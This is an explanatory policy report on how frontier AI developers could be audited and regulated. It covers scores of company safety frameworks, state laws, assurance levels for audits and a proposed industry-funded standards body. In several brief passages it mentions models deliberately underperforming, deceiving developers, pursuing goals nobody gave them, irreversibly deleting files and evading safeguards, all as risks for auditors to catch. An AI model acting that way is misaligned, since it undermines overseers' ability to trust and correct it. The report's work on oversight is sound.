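Amazon, Nvidia, Magic and Naver also scored zero on internal audit. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, earned its 90% by promising annual external audits of compliance with its framework, which SaferAI had helped to write. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

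An auditor would find many procedures to check in these frameworks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. Naver scored 10% overall but 90% for stating when it repeats its evaluations. It says it repeats them every three months, or whenever performance rises sixfold, which anyone with dated test logs could verify.

The same auditor would have far fewer commitments about results to check. Eight companies scored 10% or lower on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None scored above 10% on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for highly capable models without explicitly committing to them.

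xAI's record illustrates both the use of a compliance audit and its limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document reporting test results, although its framework promised to share such results. A compliance auditor could have caught this. But xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August, left them out. An auditor working from that version would have had no threshold to apply.

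These findings support the first half of the objection, that companies promise little. They provide less evidence on whether audits would make companies promise even less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, but that happened before Illinois passed its law, and competition or changing technical views could explain it. The team also scored only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices and a short document would score badly. Telling such a company apart from a careless one requires someone to inspect what happens inside the company.

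### The replies

Ball calls the objection legitimate. He answers in Hyperdimensional that developers are better placed than anyone else to write good rules, that only experience will improve those rules, and that there is too little time to wait for something better. These are good reasons to begin with the frameworks, but they do not explain why a company would tighten a rule it can be fined for breaking.

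Publicity might give developers a reason to keep their frameworks demanding. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it would at least have to explain deleting a threshold. Ball also expects large corporate customers and insurers to avoid developers that lose their certification. That pressure would work best if buyers could tell a demanding framework from an easy one. They could not do so from a report with only the finding "substantially complied", though the required assessment of internal controls might help them.

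The Act's ban on misleading statements covers more than the framework. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Suppose a manager at Alder learns that half the tools were disconnected during the cyber test, and the company keeps telling customers that its model cannot break into a well-defended network. Alder may have broken the law even though it kept every promise in its framework. New York has the same ban, but Illinois puts it in the section that the auditor must examine.

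The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so if nobody at Alder had noticed the error, the company would have a defence. The Attorney General would then have to argue that it was unreasonable not to check. The ban also does little to constrain a company that makes few public statements, or only vague ones such as "we take safety seriously", which are hard to prove false.

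Auditing rules could help in a way the drafters may not have intended. If "generally accepted auditing standards" brings the accountants' rule against vague criteria into AI audits, an auditor should report that a promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate" cannot be audited. Auditors may not do so, however, when the developer is their client.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the audit's modest scope, arguing that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but it also wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. The SaferAI scores suggest that they could begin with governance. A company that adopted the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Ball's premise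 that nobody knows how to write a good standard is therefore more persuasive for thresholds than for governance, where other industries have decades of practice. A state could already require a senior risk officer, an internal audit function and a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, a commitment on which all twelve companies scored zero.

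## The case for judging adequacy beyond the written rules

Anthropic promised outside reviews of its safety framework that would cover procedure but not outcomes. Supporters of adequacy and readiness reviews want auditors to judge outcomes too, even at a company that has kept all its published commitments.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors set out the most developed version of this view in January 2026. The co-authors include Dean Ball, so the supporters of compliance audits and of adequacy reviews overlap somewhat. Others work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. Co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

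### What the auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as using secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards include industry best practices as well as the company's own policies and any applicable regulations, so a developer that weakens its own framework is still judged against what its competitors do.

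The audits would cover four kinds of risk. The first is intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud. The second is unintended behaviour, such as a model irreversibly deleting a customer's files or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The third is information security, which covers sabotage and the theft of models and data. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm.

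These categories were checked against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. They covered every entry except those that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. Slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, are deliberately outside the scope.

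California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover the social category, so an audit of compliance with them would not examine how a developer responds to users who become dependent on a chatbot. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns in a paper that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The social category only partly addresses this concern because its examples are about mental health, not discrimination.

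Brundage and colleagues organize their proposal around eight principles: a broad scope of risks, a focus on the whole company, stated levels of assurance, deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigorous methods and clear reports. Several of these involve compromises. Auditors need sensitive material from the developer, but they also need to keep their tests secret from it, because it might otherwise train its models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose a secure test environment that protects both sides. They also say that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, but that specialists who do hold shares could still contribute if they disclose them, because excluding them all might leave too few experts.

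### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may check the flagship product but not a riskier internal version. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the same model behaves differently. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out a long chain of actions. And a company may protect its public service well but its training servers badly. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and anyone who steals a model can run it without the company's filters.

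To avoid these errors, a lead auditor would combine evidence about models and software, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware evidence matters because a developer that cannot account for its chips may not know everything its staff are training, or may be hiding something. Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust the rest. For example, a test report is less credible if its writer's bonus depended on the launch date.

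Brundage has continued to press this point. In an April interview for *Scaling Laws*, he and Rozenshtein discussed the weaknesses of the California and New York laws and the case for auditing organizations instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues mostly give favourable examples because they expect companies to fix many problems before the auditor publishes. Readers would then need to know what the auditor originally found, because otherwise a company that fixed ten serious faults would look the same as one that had none.

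The costs below are rough, uncertain estimates. The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
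| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor sends it questions and tasks through the same kind of interface that customers use, but can also test several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off some filters. The company supplies an organization chart, written statements about how it trained the system and a limited set of internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries to provoke misbehaviour and interviews a few key staff. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

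This conclusion would be wrong if the model had abilities that only more skilful testing could reveal, or if the company's documents did not match what its staff do. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would not detect deliberate concealment. The paper concedes that some professions would not call this an audit, but still recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

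AAL-2 covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. Auditors see part of the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and minutes of its decisions. They interview staff from several departments, including security and product. They also repeat some of the company's tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the version they examined is the one customers use. They might then report that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

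An AAL-2 auditor should catch careless work, selective reporting of good results, and staff who ignore the written policy. The auditor may still miss a problem in a system that wasn't sampled, or a training project that managers keep secret. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could mean, for example, those that within the past year built a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. It also calls for accredited organizations to do the audits, and for the field to create the accreditation programme this requires.

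Under AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and auditors may inspect any system or decision over several years. They have full access to the models, follow internal messages about safety, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. An auditor could then state that the records include every run above an agreed size.

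A company could defeat AAL-3 only by tampering with the monitoring equipment, colluding with others or using compromised hardware. Someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would therefore still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. The money for these audits must come from outside the company.

AAL-4 is designed to catch a determined and well-funded cheat, and it borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, chips produce cryptographic proof of what they are running, and inspectors destroy some chips to check for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The auditor might confirm that a company had respected an agreed limit on training for dangerous abilities, even if the company had tried to evade it. Only an entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in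 well-studied cryptography, should defeat these checks.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement. In January 2026, they considered AAL-4 infeasible. They don't yet recommend either of the top two levels for general use, but they do recommend research and pilot projects.

### One claim at two levels

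Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, says the weights of its newest model are protected from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads Alder's security policy and receives a written statement that only 12 engineers can open the weight files. The head of security confirms this in an interview. The auditor can also question the model, but this reveals almost nothing about where the company stores it. After four weeks, the auditor reports finding no glaring gap in the controls that Alder described. If the list of engineers is out of date, the report is still accurate about what the auditor saw, but the weights are less safe than a reader would think.

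At AAL-2, the auditor spends several months on the question and brings in a security firm. The team compares the list with the actual permissions on two storage systems and finds that 41 people can open the files, including a contractor who has left. The security firm tries to copy a dummy file of the same size, and Alder's alarm goes off after six minutes. Alder removes the 29 unnecessary accounts. The auditor reports that the controls on these two systems now work as described, explains what was wrong, and notes that the team did not inspect a third copy in a customer's data centre.

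The second report is much more useful, but neither shows that the protection is adequate. Six minutes may be quick enough to stop a disgruntled employee and far too slow to stop a foreign intelligence service. Although more evidence makes the auditor surer of the six-minute figure, someone still has to decide which kinds of thief Alder must be able to stop.

### How to judge without a settled standard

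Older industries offer only limited help to an auditor without settled criteria. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the 2026 revision of established risk-management guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. An auditor therefore has to assemble criteria from several sources.

One source is the developer's own reasoning, set out in a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step, and the method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Alder might argue that the most likely thief is an employee acting alone and that copying the weights takes at least 40 minutes, while the alarm sounds within ten and a guard can cut the connection within another ten. The auditor can test each step and might find that the alarm works but nobody answers it at night.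 The auditor can also question the premise by asking why Alder ignored foreign governments. Auditors would verify most or all aspects of a safety case at AAL-2 and every material aspect at AAL-3.

A safety case commits the company to an argument that others can challenge, unlike a vague promise in a framework. But the company frames that argument, and an auditor who only checks its steps may miss a danger the company left out. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and methods, and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

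Auditors who work with several developers can also compare them. If four companies require two people to approve any copying of weights and Alder requires one, Alder should have to explain why. The comparison shows what is practical, and auditors can pass good methods on to weaker companies, though they might also leak trade secrets between competitors. A more basic problem is that the best company in a young industry may not be good enough. The highest-scoring safety framework in SaferAI's assessment earned only 34%, so matching it would be a weak defence.

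If neither method settles the matter, the auditor must rely on expert judgement. Accountants do not accept an auditor's private expectations as criteria, but experts can write their expectations down before they begin. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance and, in some cases, registering the questions, measures and conditions for success before anyone knows the results. A security specialist would then have to state the longest acceptable alarm delay, say five minutes, before learning that Alder's alarm takes six. Others might still dispute the number, but the specialist could not choose it to suit the result.

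The experts must also understand the work they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also says, in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. Brundage and colleagues would supply this expertise by letting a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

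Finally, auditors can report something more informative than pass or fail. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a scheme with four ratings. The lowest means the auditor did not get enough access to judge, and the highest means adequate access and adequate compliance with best practices and state-of-the-art industry standards. The auditor rates each stage of an AI system's life, and the lowest of these ratings determines the overall rating. Excellent testing therefore cannot make up for poor monitoring after release, and a company cannot improve its rating by withholding evidence of a weakness.

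Using the lowest score can give a company with one problem the same rating as a company with six, so readers need written findings to tell them apart. The audit reports that Brundage and colleagues describe would state their scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, and the conclusions with reasons, and would recommend fixes. For Alder, the recommendation "stop the alarm going unanswered at night" would be more useful than a rating of two out of four.

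### Readiness for the next model

Adequacy concerns the models a company already has. Readiness is harder to judge because the auditor must consider models that do not yet exist, and accountants normally refuse to say whether a process will keep working after the audit. Brundage and colleagues deal with this partly by attaching conditions and an expiry to the auditor's conclusions. A certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and would lapse or be downgraded if any of these changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

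They would also match the timing of checks to how fast each part of a company changes, much as Gomez and colleagues propose for internal audits. The parts that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture and incident response, are the best evidence of readiness. An auditor cannot measure the cyber skills of Alder's next model before it exists, but can check whether the head of testing has ever delayed a launch, what happened afterwards, and how long the company took to close its last serious security gap. Peer reviewers in the nuclear industry look for similar signs. But the AALs include no separate grade for readiness, and a company could handle this year's problems well and still be unprepared for a model that improves much faster than expected. To test for that, a reviewer would have to add an exercise, such as asking Alder's managers to respond to a simulated result twice as bad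 as any they had seen.

### Consistency, appeals and penalties

One objection to such judgements is that two auditors could examine the same company and disagree. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since loose standards would let companies seek out a lenient auditor. But rigid standards would turn the audit into a checklist that companies learn to satisfy without becoming safer. Manheim and colleagues likewise argue that fixed AI standards multiply, contradict one another and quickly go out of date. Agreement between auditors is also of little use if they agree on the answer to the wrong question, as any two compliance auditors would have done with Alder's cyber test.

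Brundage and colleagues would therefore set a fixed process but leave auditors some freedom over methods. Auditors would record their evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another team with the same access to repeat the key steps. An oversight body, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American regulator of accounting firms, could order a second team to redo an audit and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. Independent watchdogs would measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This plan is a sensible way to find out whether auditors' judgements are reliable, but it is not yet evidence that auditors agree.

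A company also needs a way to contest a judgement. Under the proposal it could correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record these objections and, where appropriate, publish them with the answers. Unresolved disputes could go to arbitration. The company would not be allowed to negotiate the conclusion itself, although a small audit firm may find it difficult to refuse a large client. Auditors might also refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

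The public would find it harder to object because it would normally see only a summary or a redacted report. The auditor would confirm that the company's summary was fair, and an arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, doubts that decisions about redaction can be purely technical. She called redaction a "political and commercial question" when speaking to Krywko about Anthropic's plans for embedded evaluators.

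Penalties are the hardest problem for this approach. A fine is fair only if the company could have known the rule beforehand, and Alder could not have known that a particular reviewer would want an alarm within five minutes. Brundage and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because the fines they propose are for auditors who seriously violate auditing standards. They expect pressure on developers to come from customers, investors and insurers, and from governments that require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

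The paper acknowledges that this pressure doesn't reach every developer, since some sell nothing to businesses or governments. A legal duty to undergo audits could cover those developers, but would raise the question of what auditors should check besides existing rules and the company's own policies. The paper doesn't recommend a particular answer, but it mentions a proposal for governments to set an acceptable level of risk and let private bodies work out how to achieve it.

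Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, doubts that outside testers can change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast. CDT warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a favourable report from a respected auditor might reassure customers about risks the auditor never examined.

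Adequacy reviews are better suited to finding and fixing problems than to punishing them. A legislature could still fine companies for conduct that is easier to prove, such as refusing access, misleading an auditor, or leaving a serious finding unanswered for 90 days. A court would not have to decide whether the auditor's finding was correct. Some companies would answer every finding but change nothing, and stopping them would require a public authority with the power to order repairs.

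### AVERI and the search for a gold standard

Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, alongside the paper on 15 January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI would work to establish auditing standards. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal by then, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders include charitable foundations, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of frontier developers. No single donor provides most of the money.

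In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described AVERI as a think tank that would build tools for other auditors and run pilot audits with companies to show that the work is possible. It does not intend to become a large audit firm. One early tool, BenchRisk, assesses the quality of the tests that developers use on their models. An auditor could apply it to a company's secret tests and report on their quality without revealing their contents.

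AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that AVERI co-founded. This auditing standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and bars payment that depends on the result. It also supports evaluators' freedom to choose methods, and covers disclosure of who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. An auditor could follow AEF-1 at Alder and still have no guidance on how quickly an alarm should sound.

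Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed "gold standard". It would specify, for example, when a company must show auditors how it trained a model, and whether the auditors should work on company laptops or on its premises to keep that information safe. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, told NPR that evaluation is part of a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it.

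In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. California Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

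## The case for an industry-funded standards body under government supervision

Somebody has to write the gold standard that Brundage wants, pay for the work and keep the standard up to date. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization to do this. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Such a body is called a self-regulatory organization.

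### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that commercial and geopolitical competition has pushed AI ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He wants the United States to create a standards body that would write tests for the most capable models. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help run the national security tests. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

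State laws identify frontier developers by computing power and revenue, but Hassabis would use benchmark scores, which the body would update regularly. His rules could cover any model above the threshold, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights are public. A benchmark threshold can catch a powerful model trained cheaply, but someone has to test a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

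At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. They would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also support a market of third-party auditors and, if the situation were serious enough, coordinate a slowdown among developers.

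Under Hassabis's proposal, a frontier model would have to pass review before release in the US market once the review process had proved "effective and robust". He wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He does not explain who would decide whether the process was effective and robust, or on what evidence, so developers could prolong the voluntary stage by disputing the tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal agency that can block a release from the first day.

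### How FINRA's rules become binding

Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. These figures come from *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), which Mark Thomas wrote while he was a student at Harvard Law School.

FINRA's board approves a proposed rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. A substantial revision needs the SEC's approval and often takes a few months. FINRA used this route in January 2026 to amend its rules on corporate financing and private placements, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) records. Minor or uncontroversial changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA changed its registration requirements this way in the summer, according to the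 SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). The SEC can itself add to or delete from FINRA's rules.

FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. On 5 November 2026, FINRA fined one brokerage $4.2 million, partly for approving more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking customers' identities. Over 50 customers had sent a picture of a landscape instead of an identity document, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). The firm consented to the fine without admitting or denying the findings. Some of the failures dated back to 2020, and an AI regulator that took as long to act would be fining companies over models that customers had long stopped using.

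### Why copy it

Thomas begins by arguing that a developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to competitors. He gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in binding itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Compulsory membership would hold every developer to the same rule, so a company would lose less by being careful. A statute could also exempt safety coordination from antitrust law, which would remove one of the legal risks of the accord's meetings.

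The people who best understand how a frontier model works mostly work for its developer. A self-regulatory organization could have them serve on the technical committees that draft rules, and it could pay its own staff market wages. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. He accepts that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay that much, collect fees from industry and skip the usual rulemaking delays. But Congress has never given a direct regulator all these freedoms, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations.

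The most attractive part of the design is FINRA's procedure for turning an examiner's finding into a rule, which Ball's plan lacks. Suppose an examiner discovers the disconnected tools in Alder's cyber test. The examiner's colleagues could draft a short amendment requiring testers to confirm that every tool works, and file it as a minor change. The amendment would bind all developers at once. Under Illinois's law, the same discovery might end up as a recommendation in one company's redacted report. This fast track for minor changes would not help with the hardest decisions, though, because a rule setting the first limit on cyber capability would hardly qualify.

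Members might also write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the members' response was inadequate. This would give industry a reason to write the rule first.

### Industry money and the board

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but doubt that its usual safeguards are enough. They compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers they rated. FINRA guards against such conflicts with a board on which public governors outnumber industry governors, 12 to 10 by Thomas's count. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection can weaken as the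 public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

FINRA's history supports their concern. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market properly and that the market's dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The settlement required substantial public representation. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it give industry governors a majority of one or two seats over public governors, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict behind the original order, and that independent adjudicators and SEC oversight would remain. Even if FINRA is right about stockbroking, advocates of an AI version can't cite its public majority as a lasting safeguard, and Congress would have to write such a majority into the statute.

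Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a separate majority of the industry governors. This should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let developers reject any candidate who seemed too strict.

Thomas would dilute the influence of any single developer's money by funding the body through a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. This would only partly work, because Google and Microsoft are large providers as well as developers. An AI body might also have only a dozen members, whereas FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms. Thomas thinks a small membership would be easier to watch and expects rivals to want each other inspected, but he concedes that each member would have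 far more influence. Steele (2026) draws a stricter lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concluding that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### CFR's plan to split the work

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the body's work into three functions, each with its own structure and funding. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies should not fund them. Infrastructure means shared testing tools, which the companies would fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organization with long experience of classified work, could partner with a civil liberties group such as CDT.

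For Alder's cyber test, the specification would state how many successful break-ins count as a failure. The infrastructure would be the simulated network and the software that logs each attempt, and an outside team would run the test. Alder could help pay for the network but not for setting the pass mark. Its funding commitment would run for several years and be tied to a commitment to provide access, including to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw one and keep the other.

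This separation addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a board majority does, but it loses some of what Thomas values because developers' experts would have less influence over the rules. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the neutral money. Writing specifications should cost much less than running large tests, so a government grant or a group of foundations might cover it. Developers would still have some indirect influence if they build the test network, because they would help decide which weaknesses a test can reveal.

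### Spies, allies and immature tests

An organization with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Its findings could also be dangerous. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a FINRA inspection has never produced a national security secret, but an AI evaluation could uncover a new way to attack critical software. Under their proposal, the organization would publish unclassified ratings, share confidential findings with the developer, and restrict details of dangerous capabilities to people with security clearance. A small group of cleared intelligence officials could advise on threats but would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want these boundaries settled before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits. Disclosure rules would not prevent theft of the models, though,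 and dividing evaluations among several institutions might give thieves more targets.

Allied governments may not trust the results. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for tests of matters such as privacy. Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the rules without giving them votes, since Congress would never let a Chinese company help write the rules. In the longer run he favours an idea from a Google white paper, under which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

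Models with downloadable weights are harder to control because their developers may have no American business to lose. Thomas would hold the companies that deploy them in the United States responsible and have the supervising agency keep a register of models that had passed. He admits that a determined individual could still obtain a banned model.

Hassabis's plan is to make tests compulsory once they have been shown to be robust, but testing may be too immature for that order to work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models outgrow benchmarks, that testers often leave uncertainty unreported, and that a certificate for one version soon loses its meaning. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early evaluations as provisional. Hassabis would instead have each model pass an assessment before release. Quarterly updates and secret tests would make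 that assessment harder to game, but would not show how well its scores predict harm. If that remains uncertain, officials may have to either make the tests compulsory before anyone can show that they are robust or wait indefinitely.

### Would it remain self-regulation?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that a private regulator can stay both powerful and private. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more authority over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions.

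The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power without government control. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking an AI model could be as serious for its developer as expulsion is for a FINRA member, so a private body might have to wait for a government agency when it most needed to act quickly.

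The drift that Cato describes continues. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of securities trading that FINRA and the exchanges run together. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC said the system was hard to administer because its governance was spread across 29 owners.

Cato would set up several specialist bodies, each answering to an agency that already knows the field. One for cybersecurity might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would set common thresholds and minimum tests. The private bodies would test and advise, but only a federal agency could decide to fine a developer or block a model.

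Thomas would also leave the heaviest penalties to government, so he and Cato disagree mainly over whether to have one body or many. Specialists would probably write better biology tests than generalists. But the developer of a general-purpose model would need to satisfy several bodies, and some risks, such as a model deceiving its developers, don't clearly fall under any existing agency.

### A board for auditors only

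Manheim and colleagues propose a board with a much narrower job. It would continually update the methods auditors use and answer questions about new cases, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for accountants. Auditors would establish facts, and legislators and regulators would decide what is acceptable. An accountant who finds that a company is insolvent has still done a successful audit. Similarly, an AI auditor could determine whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books without ruling on whether it should have.

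Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report serious failures even when the developer has fixed them before release. They would also make auditors' confidentiality agreements public, so that readers know what an auditor may have had to leave out. A board of this kind could supply the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois's law requires but nobody has written. It would also raise fewer constitutional problems, since it could not block anything. But Alder could then receive an excellent audit, learn that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway. Manheim and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this limit, because elsewhere in the paper they want standards groups to define tests that models must pass when new dangers emerge, and those tests would be safety standards.

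### What exists now

Two industry organizations already do part of this work, but neither can compel a developer to do anything. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it by April 2026, and it coordinates risk management among its members. He would turn it into the self-regulatory organization by adding compulsory membership, legal authority and a supervising agency. Manheim and colleagues welcomed the Forum's interest in standards but warned that its involvement could let the industry keep control of their content.

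The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June. Appia is meant to turn broad international standards into public specifications that an assessor can check. One layer of the specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will contain the material needed to assess them. Appia's first 13 members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, but not Anthropic or Meta.

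Appia's specifications will let companies pass evidence along the supply chain. If Alder shows its model meets one part of the specification, a hospital software company that uses the model can rely on that evidence and test only what it has added. The company would still have to check whether its changes had weakened Alder's safeguards. Appia covers AI products in general, so it is closer to a writer of assessment criteria than to a regulator of frontier developers.

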